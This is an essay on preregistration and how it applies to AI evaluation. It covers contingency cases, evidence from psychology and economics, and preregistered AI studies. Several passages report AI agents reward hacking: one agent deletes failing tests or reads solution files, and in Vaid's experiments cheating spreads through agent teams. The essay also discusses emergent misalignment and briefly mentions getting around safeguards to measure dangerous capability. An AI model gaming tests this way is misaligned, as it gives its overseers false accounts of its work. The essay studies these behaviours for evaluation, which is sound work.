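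PREP-Eval allows documented changes after pilots and also after the full data are in. Evaluators may revise the analysis after a first look at the data, including the rules for excluding data. Carro and colleagues consider deviations completely acceptable if the evaluators can explain them clearly. That standard is too generous once evaluators have seen the full data, because they can then think of a clear explanation for excluding whatever is inconvenient. Readers therefore also need the result without the exclusion.

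In July 2026, evaluation bodies from ten governments issued *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Under this guidance, evaluators who adjust prompts and settings as they go should record what they changed in each iteration, why, and how it affected the results. They should also keep the settings they discarded and label every log as a debugging run, a development run or a final run. A reader with these records could count how many prompts the evaluators tried before the reported one.

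The guidance also recommends dividing the test questions into three sets: two to five questions for trying things out, 70–80% for tuning, and 20–30% that nobody looks at until the tuning is finished. The network offers these shares only as a starting point, because the number of questions in a set usually matters more than its share of the total. A very large benchmark doesn't need 70% of its questions for tuning. With only 100 questions, the final score might be based on 25 of them, and a score of 50% would have a margin of error of about 20 points either way.

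However, no plan will foresee everything. The six cases below are worth settling in advance because each is either common in AI evaluation or important.

### The provider retires the model

Suppose the company behind Alder 4 withdraws the model after the chemistry team has collected all of its answers to 1,000 of the 1,600 questions. The team should compare the two models on those 1,000. The company did not choose the date because of the team's scores, so stopping there favors neither model, provided the team was asking the questions in random order. The margin of error grows from 2 points to about 2.5. If nobody has looked at the scores, the team can file the change as an amendment the same day.

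The team should not finish the evaluation with Alder 4.1, even if the company describes the two models as equivalent, because the combined score would not measure either model. A comparison with Alder 4.1 is a new study and needs its own plan. The team's original decision is already settled, because the old model no longer exists and the team can't keep it.

### The grader has a bug

The team first measures a gain of 5 points for Alder 5, with an interval from 3 to 7, so under the plan the team keeps Alder 4. Someone then notices that the grader has been marking "0.50 mol" wrong when the reference answer is "0.5 mol". Alder 5 writes the extra zero more often than Alder 4, so fixing the bug raises the gain to 7 points, with an interval from 5 to 9. Under the plan, the team would now replace Alder 4.

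The team should fix the bug and use the corrected score, whichever model benefits, because the two answers are chemically the same. But the team might not have looked for bugs if it had liked the first result, so fixing only this one isn't enough. The chemists should also check a fresh random sample of both models' answers, including some that the grader marked right, without knowing which model wrote them. The team should then regrade everything and publish both the first result and the corrected one. The International Network recommends giving each bug fix its own version number, which lets readers see which grader produced which score.

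### The model refuses a third of the questions

Alder 5 refuses a third of the chemistry questions and gets 90% of the others right. The registered rule counts refusals as wrong, so its score is 60%, below Alder 4's 71%. Excluding the refused questions would raise Alder 5's score to 90%.

The team should keep its rule. A student whose tutor refuses to answer has not been helped, so the rule fits the purpose of the test, and the team chose it before knowing which model's score it would lower. The 90% is worth reporting as an additional result, with the refusal rate, but it isn't comparable with the 71% because the refused questions may have been the hard ones. Alder 4's score on the questions that Alder 5 answered would be a fairer comparison. If the plan had contained no rule for refusals, the team would have to report both scores and say that the outcome depends on which one is used.

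In a test for dangerous capabilities, the same rule could understate what the model can do. A model that refuses a third of the questions about pathogens may be able to answer them once someone finds a way around its safeguards. The evaluators can report the registered score as a measure of the model with its safeguards on. To assess the underlying capability, they need a second test with the safeguards removed, which they should file as an addition to the plan before running it.

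### The model exploits a flaw in the task

A coding agent passes 60 of 100 programming tasks. The transcripts show that in 20 of those 60, it deleted the test that its program was failing or found a file containing the solution. Under the registered rule, a task counts as solved if the final tests pass.

For a claim about programming ability, the evaluators should depart from the rule and count those 20 as failures, because the rule no longer measures what they registered it to measure. They should also report 60%. The agent might have solved some of the 20 if the shortcut had been closed, so its true score probably lies between 40% and 60%. Repairing and rerunning the tasks would narrow that range.

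Evaluators are more likely to read the transcripts when a score surprises them, so they could penalize one model for something its rivals also did. They should search every model's transcripts the same way, and have someone who doesn't know which model is which decide what counts as an exploit. They should also look for impossible tasks, which lower scores. If the study is about whether models cheat, the 20 exploits are the result and the evaluators should not correct for them.

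### Someone finds a better prompt

After the chemistry results are in, a team member finds a prompt that raises Alder 5's score by four points. The registered result should stand as the answer to the registered question. The new score belongs in the exploratory part of the report, because the team tuned the prompt on questions it had already used and may not have put the same effort into Alder 4. The team still has about 4,400 unused questions, so it can register a second test, search for a better prompt for both models, and compare the models on new questions.

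Evaluators who find a higher score for a dangerous capability should tell the developer at once, before the second test, and label the figure as provisional. A false alarm may delay a release by a few weeks, but a missed danger could do far more harm. Evaluators can then confirm the figure on tasks they didn't use to find the prompt.

### A developer rewrites the threshold before a release

A developer has registered that it will add expensive safeguards if its next model solves at least 12 of 40 virology tasks. The model solves 14. The developer then announces that some tasks were easier than its experts had believed, and raises the threshold to 16.

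The developer should apply the old threshold to this release. It may be right about the tasks, but it is judging its own model after seeing the score, with money at stake. The change also resembles outcome switching in medicine, because the data stay the same and only the standard for success changes. The developer can propose the higher threshold for its next model, explain why, and let outside experts assess the proposal before anyone tests that model. If it believes the tasks are so flawed that the threshold is meaningless, it should commission a new test and keep the safeguards until the results arrive.

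Lowering the threshold to 10 would raise less suspicion, because the developer would be acting against its own interest. It should still disclose the change.

Developers might avoid this criticism by moving the threshold shortly before the official test, which would formally be an amendment. But developers usually test early versions of a model during training, and one that has seen those versions solve 13 or 14 tasks can predict the official score quite well. A threshold change should count as an amendment only if the developer also publishes the dates and scores of its earlier tests, and they show that it could not have known whether the model would score above or below the threshold.

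## Whether preregistration makes results more reliable

Most comparisons find fewer positive results in preregistered studies than in others, but none establishes that preregistration is the cause. Mellor et al., introducing registration templates for toxicologists, write that "Preregistration seems to work". That is fair for registered reports and, less certainly, for detailed analysis plans. But ordinary preregistrations usually get no outside review, and the most closely matched comparison of studies with and without them found no difference in how often the studies reported success.

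### Fewer positive results

P-hacking and selective publication both increase the share of published hypotheses that the data seem to support. If preregistration curbs them, that share should fall. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, tested this by comparing registered reports in psychology with ordinary papers. Schäfer and Schwarz (2019), in *The Meaningfulness of Effect Sizes in Psychological Research*, and Toth and colleagues (2021) combined registered reports with ordinary preregistrations. Van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues (2023), in *Preregistration in practice*, excluded registered reports. *Brain Association Studies in 2024* covered research that links brain measurements to psychological traits, and Wiseman and Watt covered parapsychology.

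| Comparison | Kind of registration | Positive, registered | Positive, not registered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheel and colleagues | Registered reports | 44% of 71 papers | 96% of 152 papers |
| Toth and colleagues | Both kinds | 48% | 66% |
| Schäfer and Schwarz | Both kinds | 64% | 79% |
| van den Akker and colleagues | Ordinary | 69%, in 193 studies | 68%, in 193 studies |
| *Brain Association Studies in 2024* | Any mention of a plan | 81% of 26 studies | 97% of 489 studies |
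| Wiseman and Watt | Registry that reviews plans | 16% of 100 hypotheses | 47% of 204 hypotheses |

The rows measure different things, so only the two percentages within a row are comparable. In the brain research, for example, a study counted as positive if it had at least one significant result.

Scheel and colleagues found by far the largest gap. They took the first hypothesis in each paper and counted partial support as positive, which helps explain the 96%. A registered report combines a plan, expert review and a promise to publish, so the comparison can't show which of these contributes to the gap. Some researchers may also choose the format because they doubt an effect and want a journal that will publish a null result.

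Van den Akker and colleagues matched their studies more closely, pairing each preregistered paper with an unregistered one from the same year that cited much of the same literature. The two groups reported success about equally often, at 69% for preregistered studies and 68% for unregistered ones, but the team's counting method may have hidden a difference. For preregistered studies, the team looked up the result for each hypothesis in the plan but could not count hypotheses that the paper had dropped. If authors dropped the failures, the 69% is too high. For unregistered studies, the team counted almost every result in the results section, including minor ones that nobody had a motive to p-hack, so the 68% may be too low. The margin of error is also wide. If the true share in unregistered studies is 68%, the share in preregistered ones could be anywhere from about 55% to 79%.

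### A field where most positive results are probably false

Parapsychology offers an unusual check on false positives. If psychic powers do not exist, sound experiments should support them only by chance, about 5% of the time at the usual threshold. The unregistered studies supported their hypotheses at nine times that rate, and the registered ones at three times. Registration was therefore associated with far fewer probable false positives, but many remained. Wiseman and Watt note that preregistration doesn't fix other flaws, such as participants picking up clues through their ordinary senses.

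The registry, at the University of Edinburgh, is stricter than OSF or AsPredicted. Its administrators review every confirmatory plan and have asked for revisions to almost all of them. Researchers cannot alter or withdraw a plan once testing begins. Wiseman and Watt suspect that this scrutiny explains why they found a difference and van den Akker's team did not. The explanation is plausible, but Watt co-founded the registry, and she and Wiseman coded the results themselves. Some null results may also be missing, since eight of the 53 confirmatory studies had no reported results yet and researchers had abandoned five more.

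### Smaller effects

P-hacking also exaggerates effect sizes. Schäfer and Schwarz drew 900 unregistered studies at random from a century of psychology and compared them with the 93 preregistered ones they could find. They converted most of the effects to correlations, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The median correlation was 0.36 in the unregistered studies and 0.16 in the preregistered ones.

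Preregistration can't explain the whole gap. More than half of the preregistered studies were replications, which often find smaller effects than the originals. The preregistered group also contained more experiments that compared separate groups of people, and most of the gap was in those experiments (0.34 against 0.12). It was much smaller in experiments that measured the same people repeatedly (0.38 against 0.31).

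Sample size matters too. The median sample was 89 participants in studies without preregistration and 268 in preregistered ones. With 89 participants, a correlation must reach about 0.21 to be significant, but with 268 it needs to reach only about 0.12. If journals publish mainly significant results, the smaller studies will report larger effects even if nobody p-hacks.

Other comparisons found less of a difference. In the matched studies of van den Akker and colleagues, the median effect size was 0.28 with preregistration and 0.30 without, and the difference in average effects was not significant. *Published correlational effect sizes in social and developmental psychology* found a slightly higher median in preregistered studies than in its whole sample, though only seven of its studies were preregistered.

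### Registration alone and registration with a full plan

Economists have looked for p-hacking more directly. Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2022), in *Do Pre-registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, collected 15,992 test results from 314 articles on randomized trials, published in 15 leading journals between 2018 and 2021. They compared the number of results just above the significance threshold with the number just below. Chance alone should produce similar numbers this close to the threshold, so a surplus on the significant side suggests p-hacking or selective publication.

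Registration alone made little difference. Near the threshold, results from registered trials were one to three percentage points less likely to be significant, which is within the margin of error. But among registered trials, results in this range were about ten percentage points less likely to be significant if the trial had a full pre-analysis plan.

The team also estimated how many times more likely a significant result was to be published than a nonsignificant one. A ratio of 1 would mean both were equally likely to be published.

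| Trials | Ratio |
|---|---|
| Not registered | 1.67 |
| Registered, with or without a plan | 1.65 |
| Registered without a full plan | 2.09 |
| Registered with a full plan | 1.38 |

Trials with full plans look better here partly because they are being compared with trials registered without one, which look worse than unregistered trials. The figure is 1.67 for unregistered trials and 1.38 for trials with full plans. Economists who write full plans may also differ from those who only fill in the registry's form.

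Brodeur and colleagues counted a trial as registered if its authors had registered it by the trial's end date, when they might already have had most of the data. Only 29 articles described trials registered before the start, so the finding about registration alone mostly concerns trials that were not registered before they began. The version published in 2024 reaches the same two conclusions and adds that many registrations are too vague to restrict what researchers do with their data.

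### Better planning and fuller reporting

Writing a plan may improve a study even if it doesn't prevent p-hacking. Van den Akker and colleagues found that 55% of the preregistered studies and 23% of the unregistered ones based their sample size on a power analysis, a calculation of how many participants are needed to detect an effect of a given size. The median sample was 216 people in the preregistered studies and 116 in the unregistered ones, but in the brain research the two groups had samples of about the same size.

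*Preregistration Works*, a 2026 preprint, makes a similar comparison for animal experiments. Its authors scored each paper from 0 to 1 on how fully it reported the items in ARRIVE, a standard set of guidelines for animal research. The 22 preregistered papers averaged 0.79, compared with 0.64 for 13 unregistered papers by the same researchers and 0.59 for 20 from the same journals.

Mody, Zahara and colleagues (2026) publicly reviewed the preprint in *PREreview of Preregistration Works* and objected that these results don't support its title. The sample was small, and teams that volunteer to preregister may already report their work more carefully. Some journals may enforce ARRIVE more strictly than others, and authors' reporting may have improved over time. The reviewers could not tell whether the preprint's authors had updated their registered scoring scheme before or after they began scoring.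 They also questioned whether following basic reporting guidelines is a good measure of a study's validity. These objections are sound; in particular, a paper can describe an experiment completely and still reach a false conclusion.

### Careful researchers may be the ones who register

In nearly all these comparisons, researchers decided for themselves whether to register. Suppose registration has no effect at all. Careful researchers find support for 50% of their hypotheses, while careless ones, who p-hack more, find support for 80%. If careful researchers make up 80% of those who register and 20% of those who don't, the shares of positive results will be:

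Registered: 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 80% = 56%

Not registered: 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 80% = 74%

The gap of 18 points is as large as the one Toth and colleagues found, although registration did nothing.

Selection can also hide a real benefit. Careful researchers may use larger samples and choose better hypotheses, which would give them more true positives and offset the false ones they avoid. Van den Akker and colleagues adjusted for sample size and still found no difference, but they could not adjust for the quality of the hypotheses. Their comparison also includes only published papers, so the 69% leaves out any preregistered study that found nothing and was never written up.

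Comparing registered and unregistered papers by the same authors, as in the animal research, holds a team's general habits roughly constant. But a team may register its most important study and leave its quick ones unregistered, so the papers may still differ in ways that preregistration didn't cause.

### What a better study would look like

A better study would assign preregistration at random. A research funder could require full plans from half of its approved projects, chosen by lottery, and leave the rest to work as usual. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in positive results from 68% to 58%, the funder would need about 360 studies in each group, nearly twice as many as van den Akker's team had. It would also need to collect every result, published or not, and have people score them without knowing which group each study belonged to.

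A funder that tests preregistration experimentally should also pay other laboratories to repeat a random sample of the preregistered and non-preregistered studies, to see whether the findings replicate. The share of positive results is only an indirect sign of reliability, because it also falls when researchers test worse ideas or use samples that are too small. Such an experiment would be slow and expensive, which probably explains why the evidence so far is observational.

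Studies of registration requirements are an easier substitute and include researchers who would not have volunteered to register, but the evidence from two such studies is also inconclusive. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin compared heart disease trials from before and after registration became compulsory around 2000. Of 30 earlier trials, 17 showed a benefit, compared with 2 of 25 later ones. Ordinary care also changed over those years, which may have left new treatments less room to improve on it. Brodeur and colleagues cite an unpublished study of medical journals that found no change in the pattern of p-values near the threshold after registration was required.

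### Weak theories and bad measures

Some critics think better data on p-hacking would not settle the question. In 2020, Aba Szollosi and colleagues argued that preregistration does not improve scientific reasoning or theories. In their view, a good theory determines which comparisons to make, leaving researchers little freedom to abuse. If the theory is vague, even a successful prediction registered years earlier is weak evidence that the theory is true. Preregistration also can't fix a bad measure. If the chemistry team's questions reward memorized facts, registering them won't make the score evidence of reasoning. McDermott (2022), in *Breaking free*, opposes making preregistration compulsory because it is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for good science.

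Daniël Lakens replies that preregistration has a narrower purpose. It lets readers judge the severity of a test, the same standard Lakens applies to deviations. *Promises and Pitfalls of Preregistration* (2024), a post on the philosopher Deborah Mayo's blog, compares selective reporting to a marksman who fires at a wall and then draws a target around the closest cluster of holes. The marksman may be an excellent shot, but a bad one would look just as good by this method. Choi's *Preregistration and Predictivism* connects preregistration with the older philosophical view that a theory gains more support from predicting a result than from accommodating one already known.

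The reply rebuts the claim that good theories make plans unnecessary, because few theories in psychology specify which reaction times to discard, and no theory of language models specifies how to count refusals. Another critic, Mark Rubin, argues that readers can recognize a poor rationale in a paper even if they are misled about when the authors thought of it. That may be true, but readers can't see the 19 tests an author left out.

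Szollosi's point about vague theories and bad measures still holds. A preregistered plan can show that a measure was chosen in advance, but someone has to judge whether it was the right one.

### How much weight a registered study deserves

The psychologist Luke Conway cited the comparison of 193 pairs of studies and wondered whether to dismiss preregistration altogether. Advocates responded by sending more evidence. In *I've Read the Evidence People Sent Me In Favor of Preregistration*, published in October, Conway (2026) concedes that preregistration can be useful in a small quality-control role, but opposes putting it at the center of psychology. Conway argues that advocates have exaggerated the replication crisis that justifies their movement, rely on the wrong measures of good science, and show little interest in running the right tests.

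The complaint about measures is partly justified, since most of the studies count positive results and none checks whether preregistered findings replicate more often. The claim about the crisis is weaker, because even if every hypothesis in the ordinary papers had been true, studies with an 80% chance of detecting a real effect would have succeeded 80% of the time, not 96%. Counting partial support as positive may explain some of the excess, but probably not all of it.

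Conway also objects to dismissing hundreds of unregistered studies because of one failed preregistered replication. Registration alone doesn't justify that, because the replication may have used a small sample or a poor measure. But even hundreds of studies aren't decisive if they share a bias. The unregistered parapsychology experiments supported 95 hypotheses about psychic powers, and another 95 supported in the same way would add little evidence.

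Experience in medicine supports a moderate position. In PLOS Blogs' *Study Preregistration and Avoiding the Methods Fetish/Demonization Trap*, Hilda Bastian writes that medical reviewers still check registered trials for biased reporting, and is surprised that some psychologists treat registration as proof of quality. Bastian thinks critics are wrong to reject preregistration for not solving every problem. Most attempts by journals to improve research have had little or no effect, so even a modest benefit would be worthwhile.

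### What could carry over to AI evaluation

The finding that detailed plans help more than registration alone is the most likely to carry over to AI evaluation. Evaluators have even more choices to make than economists, so a vague plan restricts them less. The benefit of plan review should also carry over, provided the reviewers are independent and can insist on changes. The gain in sample size may matter less because evaluators can easily add runs, but they still need to plan how many different questions to ask.

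Registered reports have a low share of positive results partly because journals promise to publish whatever the study finds. Companies that test their own models make no such promise, so a company could register a plan, dislike the result and publish nothing.

Outsiders would notice the missing result only if the plan was public and they were looking for it. In medicine they can look for missing results systematically because nearly all trials are registered. Bastian points out that registries can't reveal much about publication bias where registration is rare.

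A plan's date also proves less when the AI model is already available, because evaluators may have tested it privately first.

Tests for dangerous capabilities need a different measure of whether preregistration works. In psychology, fewer positive results suggest less p-hacking, but when a developer wants its model to look safe, fewer alarming results could mean more selective reporting or weaker elicitation. Researchers could adapt the economists' method and check whether published scores cluster just below the thresholds that would require safeguards, but they would need far more results than a single company publishes.

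AI researchers could also run the randomized experiment that psychology lacks, at much lower cost. Organizers could choose two models that score the same on many thousands of questions and give 200 teams a smaller set of questions. Each team would earn a bonus for reporting that one model was better. Half of the teams, chosen at random, would have to register a full plan before getting access to the models. Since the models are equally good, the organizers could count how many teams in each group wrongly claimed a difference.

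## Preregistered studies of AI systems and what they found

AI agents that work in a team can learn reward hacking (cheating on a task to pass the automated check that grades it) from one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this in 17 preregistered experiments with six advanced models and 20,111 agents.

Each agent received a programming problem in which one visible test had a deliberately wrong expected answer, so a correct program would always fail that test. The instructions told agents not to change the tests or write code that recognized the test inputs, so an agent could pass every test only by cheating. If agents couldn't complete the task, they were to write ABORT and explain why. In team conditions, agents could also open a file of their teammates' earlier submissions, usually labeled accepted or rejected.

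Some agents cheated without any example to copy. When Vaid told them that work passing the visible tests is accepted, 33% cheated in the first round. Examples made a large difference:

| What the agents had seen | Cheated | Comparison group | Cheated |
|---|---|---|---|
| A teammate's accepted cheat | 94% | Saw only honest work | 4% |
| An accepted cheat on an earlier problem | 70% | Saw an empty file on the earlier problem | 32% |
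| A cheating neighbor, in networks of 256 agents | 44% | Had no cheating neighbor | 2% |

Rejecting a cheat gave only partial protection. After an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat they saw, 34% of agents still cheated.

### What Vaid registered

Before each experiment, Vaid wrote a protocol that fixed the sample size, main outcome, comparisons and analysis code, and gave the range Vaid expected for each result. The protocol therefore combined the prediction, hypothesis and test that Ruth, Omar and Lena registered separately.

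Vaid preregistered later experiments to test several questions that earlier ones had left open. In one experiment, an honest agent's warning had no effect when it appeared as a note in the file of submissions. In another, a warning in the team chat reduced cheating, but that experiment had also removed the accepted and rejected labels, so the chat might not have caused the reduction. A third experiment varied both the warning (in the file, in the chat or absent) and the label on the cheat (accepted or none). Warnings reduced cheating before the system had accepted the cheat but largely failed afterwards.

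Outsiders can't yet check any of these plans, because Vaid stored them in the project's own code repository and will release them with the published article. Even after the release, the plans' dates will be weak evidence, since dates in such a repository normally come from the researcher's own computer and the researcher can change them. Posting a copy on OSF or AsPredicted would have taken almost no effort and would have recorded a date that the researcher couldn't change.

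Chance can't explain a gap between 4% and 94% when most conditions had 84 agents, so registration adds little on that point. It matters more for revealing unreported experiments, such as an eighteenth, if there had been one, in which cheating did not spread. Once the repository is public, readers will at least be able to compare the protocols with the experiments in the paper.

Vaid's total of 20,111 includes each agent once per round in two experiments that had several rounds. Counting each agent only once gives about 12,400. The first 14 experiments, which account for 16,129 of the 20,111, used a single model, OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. The findings about new problems, large networks and AI reviewers all come from that model. Most conditions used 14 programming problems, with six runs of each, which is a small sample of problems for a claim about programming in general.

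Vaid also combined the experiments in two pooled analyses and calls one of them the primary estimate. Vaid planned these analyses after the individual experiments and acknowledges that only the tests within each experiment are confirmatory. One of the pooled analyses drops any comparison in which no cheating occurred in either condition. This rule is common because two zeros give no usable ratio, but it means that a model that never cheated would not count against the claim.

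An informal follow-up by a software developer shows how much the setting can matter. In *Do AI Coding Agents Cheat on Tests?*, Mawer (2026) ran Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, 200 times on a small program whose tests contradicted one another. In some runs, the program already contained a cheat that a comment described as approved. No agent cheated, and none removed the existing cheat in the 80 runs where it was in the agent's code. Mawer used different models from Vaid and had no file of labeled submissions, so the result doesn't contradict Vaid's. Preregistration can show that Vaid didn't pick the conditions after seeing the results, but not how often real teams of agents work under such conditions.

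### A null result in a biology laboratory

Language models now outscore human experts on many written tests of biology, which has led to fears that they could help an amateur make a virus. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this knowledge helps people with laboratory work. The nonprofit Active Site recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Half could use the internet without AI. The other half could also use the leading models of mid-2025, with some of the usual safety filters switched off.

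The main outcome was success at three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA, and producing a harmless virus. The team registered the trial on AsPredicted before the participants began. It filed a detailed analysis plan there during or just after the trial, before the analysts learned which group each participant was in.

The first registration also covered the random assignment. The US standards agency NIST publishes new random numbers at fixed times, and the team registered in advance which times it would use, so the team could not repeat the draw until the groups looked favorable.

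Only nine people completed all three core tasks, four of the 77 with AI and five of the 76 without it.

| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks (registered main outcome) | 5.2% | 6.6% | .759 |
| Growing cells, everyone | 68.8% | 55.3% | .059 |
| Growing cells, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% | .025 |

Without the plan, the team could have reported that AI significantly helps novices grow human cells by leaving out the 25 people who had quit or missed too many sessions, as in the last row. The plan made the first row the main result and included everyone in the main sample. The team did not correct for testing four separate tasks. With the usual correction, each task would need a p-value below .0125, and neither cell result would meet that threshold.

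Hong and colleagues disclosed four changes to the trial:

| Change | When they made it |
|---|---|
| Added an easier pipetting standard, so that people who failed the first one could move on | Day 2 |
| Lowered the amount of DNA required for one assembly standard from 5 to 1 microgram | Before anyone submitted a sample |
| Lowered the standard for virus production to a fifth of the original | After the trial, before learning who was in which group |
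| Replaced the planned statistical test with one suited to small counts | Before learning who was in which group |

The third change would normally be alarming, because the team lowered the pass mark for a task in the main outcome after everyone had finished. Their explanation is reasonable, since participants had received too little DNA to reach the original standard and the new one matched what the laboratory's own staff could achieve. The blinding is more reassuring. The people judging the samples could see how many had passed but not which group they came from, so they could not have chosen a standard to favor either group. The change of statistical test did not affect the conclusion. By my calculation from the published counts, the original test would have given a p-value of about .64.

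The null result is limited evidence that AI made no difference, because far fewer people succeeded than the team assumed when it chose its sample size. It had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to succeed. The success rate with AI could plausibly be anywhere from a quarter of the rate without it to 2.6 times that rate.

To get a more precise answer, the team later fitted a statistical model to all five of the trial's tasks together and estimated that AI makes success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. The paper labels this analysis post hoc. The public summary, Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, gives a range of 0.69 to 2.4 for the benefit to an average novice. This matches the later model's estimate for the core tasks, but the summary does not mention that the registered comparison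 gave 0.24 to 2.62. Its readers would think the trial had ruled out a large harmful effect, which the registered analysis could not do.

### What experts had expected

Forecasts made the trial's null result more informative. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the main outcome before the results were known. Superforecasters are people with a record of accurate forecasts.

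| Median forecast of success at all three core tasks | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| 17 virology experts | 30% | 40% |
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The overall median forecasts imply that AI would raise the success rate by 15 percentage points. The trial's counts are compatible with anything from about 10 points worse to 7 points better. The trial was too small to rule out a modest benefit, but its results contradict what the typical forecaster expected.

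The forecasters also recorded how they would interpret future results. They estimated the risk of a human-caused disease outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or does at least $1 trillion in damage. The median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 0.7% if a repeat of the trial found success rates of 25% with AI and 5% without. This conditional estimate resembles the chemistry team's table of conclusions written in advance. If a later trial finds such a gap, an expert who dismisses it will have to explain what has changed since the forecast.

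After learning the results, 26 of the 65 people who answered a second survey lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. One of the trial's authors, writing for METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, called the advance predictions a very useful reference point.

METR had collected forecasts for an earlier trial of its own. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), experienced programmers worked on real tasks from their own projects, with AI tools allowed on only some tasks. They expected the tools to cut their working time by 24%, but the tools increased it by 19%. Afterwards, the programmers still believed they had saved time. Without the forecasts, readers might have thought in hindsight that the result was predictable.

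### Predicting a discovery that nobody planned

Some surprising results have no preregistered plan because nobody was looking for them. One example is emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code, starts to behave badly in unrelated conversations. According to *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026), Betley and colleagues discovered it by accident.

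Before publishing, Betley's team showed other researchers a list of possible experimental results that included the real ones, and asked how surprising each would be. The respondents found the real results highly surprising. A preregistered plan must be written before the team sees its results, but a survey like this can be run afterwards, as long as the respondents haven't seen them. It measures how new a finding is and doesn't protect against p-hacking. The team also knows the real results when it writes the list, so it could surround them with duller alternatives.

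Researchers can better check an accidental discovery by fixing new questions in advance and seeing whether the effect appears again. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) describes a set of 48 questions, labeled as preregistered, in the evaluation files for emergent misalignment. The questions cover subjects such as creative writing, medical advice and vulnerable users. Fixing them in advance guards against choosing the ones that produce the most shocking answers.

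A preregistered plan that fixes every question does not guard against peculiarities in the training data. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), researchers again produced misalignment through narrow training, but found it highly sensitive to minor features of the examples. A handful of good examples seemed to cure a misaligned model almost at once, but most of the apparent cure came from differences in response length.

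### When the registered analysis is not the most informative

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments by the UK's AI Security Institute and several universities on whether chatbots can change people's political opinions. In the experiments, 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. The paper identifies its analysis of all the models together as the preregistered test of whether larger models are more persuasive.

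| Models in the analysis | Extra persuasion for ten times the computing power | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All models (preregistered) | 1.59 points | 1.07 to 2.13 |
| Models that the researchers trained for conversation | 1.83 points | 1.42 to 2.25 |
| Models that AI companies trained for conversation | 0.32 points | −1.18 to 1.85 |

Someone who wanted to argue that model size doesn't matter could have published only the last row. The paper reports all three, so readers can judge for themselves. The label shows which row the team had committed to, but the second row is arguably the best evidence about size, because the researchers trained all of those models in the same way. Companies use different and undisclosed training methods, which can hide an effect of size or produce differences that look like one.

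A plan needs exact version names because versions of the same model can produce different results. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinions by 11.76 points, compared with 8.62 for the August 2024 version. In a direct comparison, the gap was 3.5 points, slightly more than the researchers would predict from a hundredfold increase in computing power.

The choice of outcome also matters, because agreeing with a statement is different from acting on it. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) therefore measured both opinions and behavior, and found sizable effects on behavior too. Data on opinions alone could not have supported that conclusion, even in a preregistered study.

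*IatroBench* (2026), a study without human participants, tests whether language models leave out medical information that people need. Eight hypotheses were registered on OSF before the second phase of data collection, and the paper compares each registered test with the one that was run. The first hypothesis was that each model's median score for harmful omissions would exceed 0.5. The registered plan excluded empty answers, but the paper instead gave GPT-5.2's empty answers a harm score of 4. It reports that under the registered rule, five of the six models met the criterion and GPT-5.2 did not (p = .08).

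The new rule may well be better, because an empty answer is no use to a patient. It also changes the result in the hypothesis's favor for GPT-5.2, the only model that would otherwise have failed. The paper gives both versions, so readers can see that the conclusion about the other five models doesn't depend on the change.

Departures from a registered plan are harder to judge when a paper gives less detail. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026), a study registered on OSF, found that the models' answers often clustered at the top or bottom of the scale, which is likely in similar studies too. The paper switched to statistical tests that cope better with such data and reports that this did not change the direction of any effect. An effect can keep its direction but gain or lose significance, so the registered tests are still worth reporting in full.

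### A registered claim that failed

*Does the way we write a theory change the program* (2026) is a strictly preregistered study of whether the format of a written theory affects the program that a language model builds from it. On August 4, 2026, the researchers sealed the introduction, the methods, the thresholds and the exact sentence they would publish for each possible verdict. An outside authority signed a timestamp for the record, and the researchers also submitted it to a public timestamping service. They did all this before generating the random numbers that assigned the samples to conditions.

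The experiment ran to completion on all 320 samples, and the verdict was "not supported" because the claim required several results together and not all of them appeared. One test did pass even the strict threshold that corrects for multiple tests. In a paper without preregistration, that test could easily have become the headline, but here the researchers had already written the conclusion they would have to publish if the full set of results did not appear.

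They also avoided overstating their sample size. The 320 samples fell into 16 blocks, and the main test treats each block as one unit, so they report an effective sample size of 16.

### Plans that only the researchers hold

"Preregistered" can mean different things in studies of models alone. *IatroBench* and the Bayesian study used OSF, and Thomas and colleagues filed their plan for the next language model on AsPredicted, so an outside registry dated all three plans. Other researchers, such as Vaid, keep the plan in their own files.

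For *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* (2026), the researchers wrote their predictions to local files before collecting the corresponding data, and recorded the time and a hash of each file. They state that these are local records, not a third-party registry, and a hash kept only on the researchers' computer doesn't prove when they computed it. One prediction was that groups of models would reach a turning point at a value of 0.435, give or take 0.03, which is precise enough for the data to contradict it.

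*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) studies what models can report about their own behavior. Its authors froze every headline claim, along with its margin and a fallback, in a repository before they scored the test questions. The repository is public, so readers can compare the plan with the results, but they still have to trust the authors that the plan came first.

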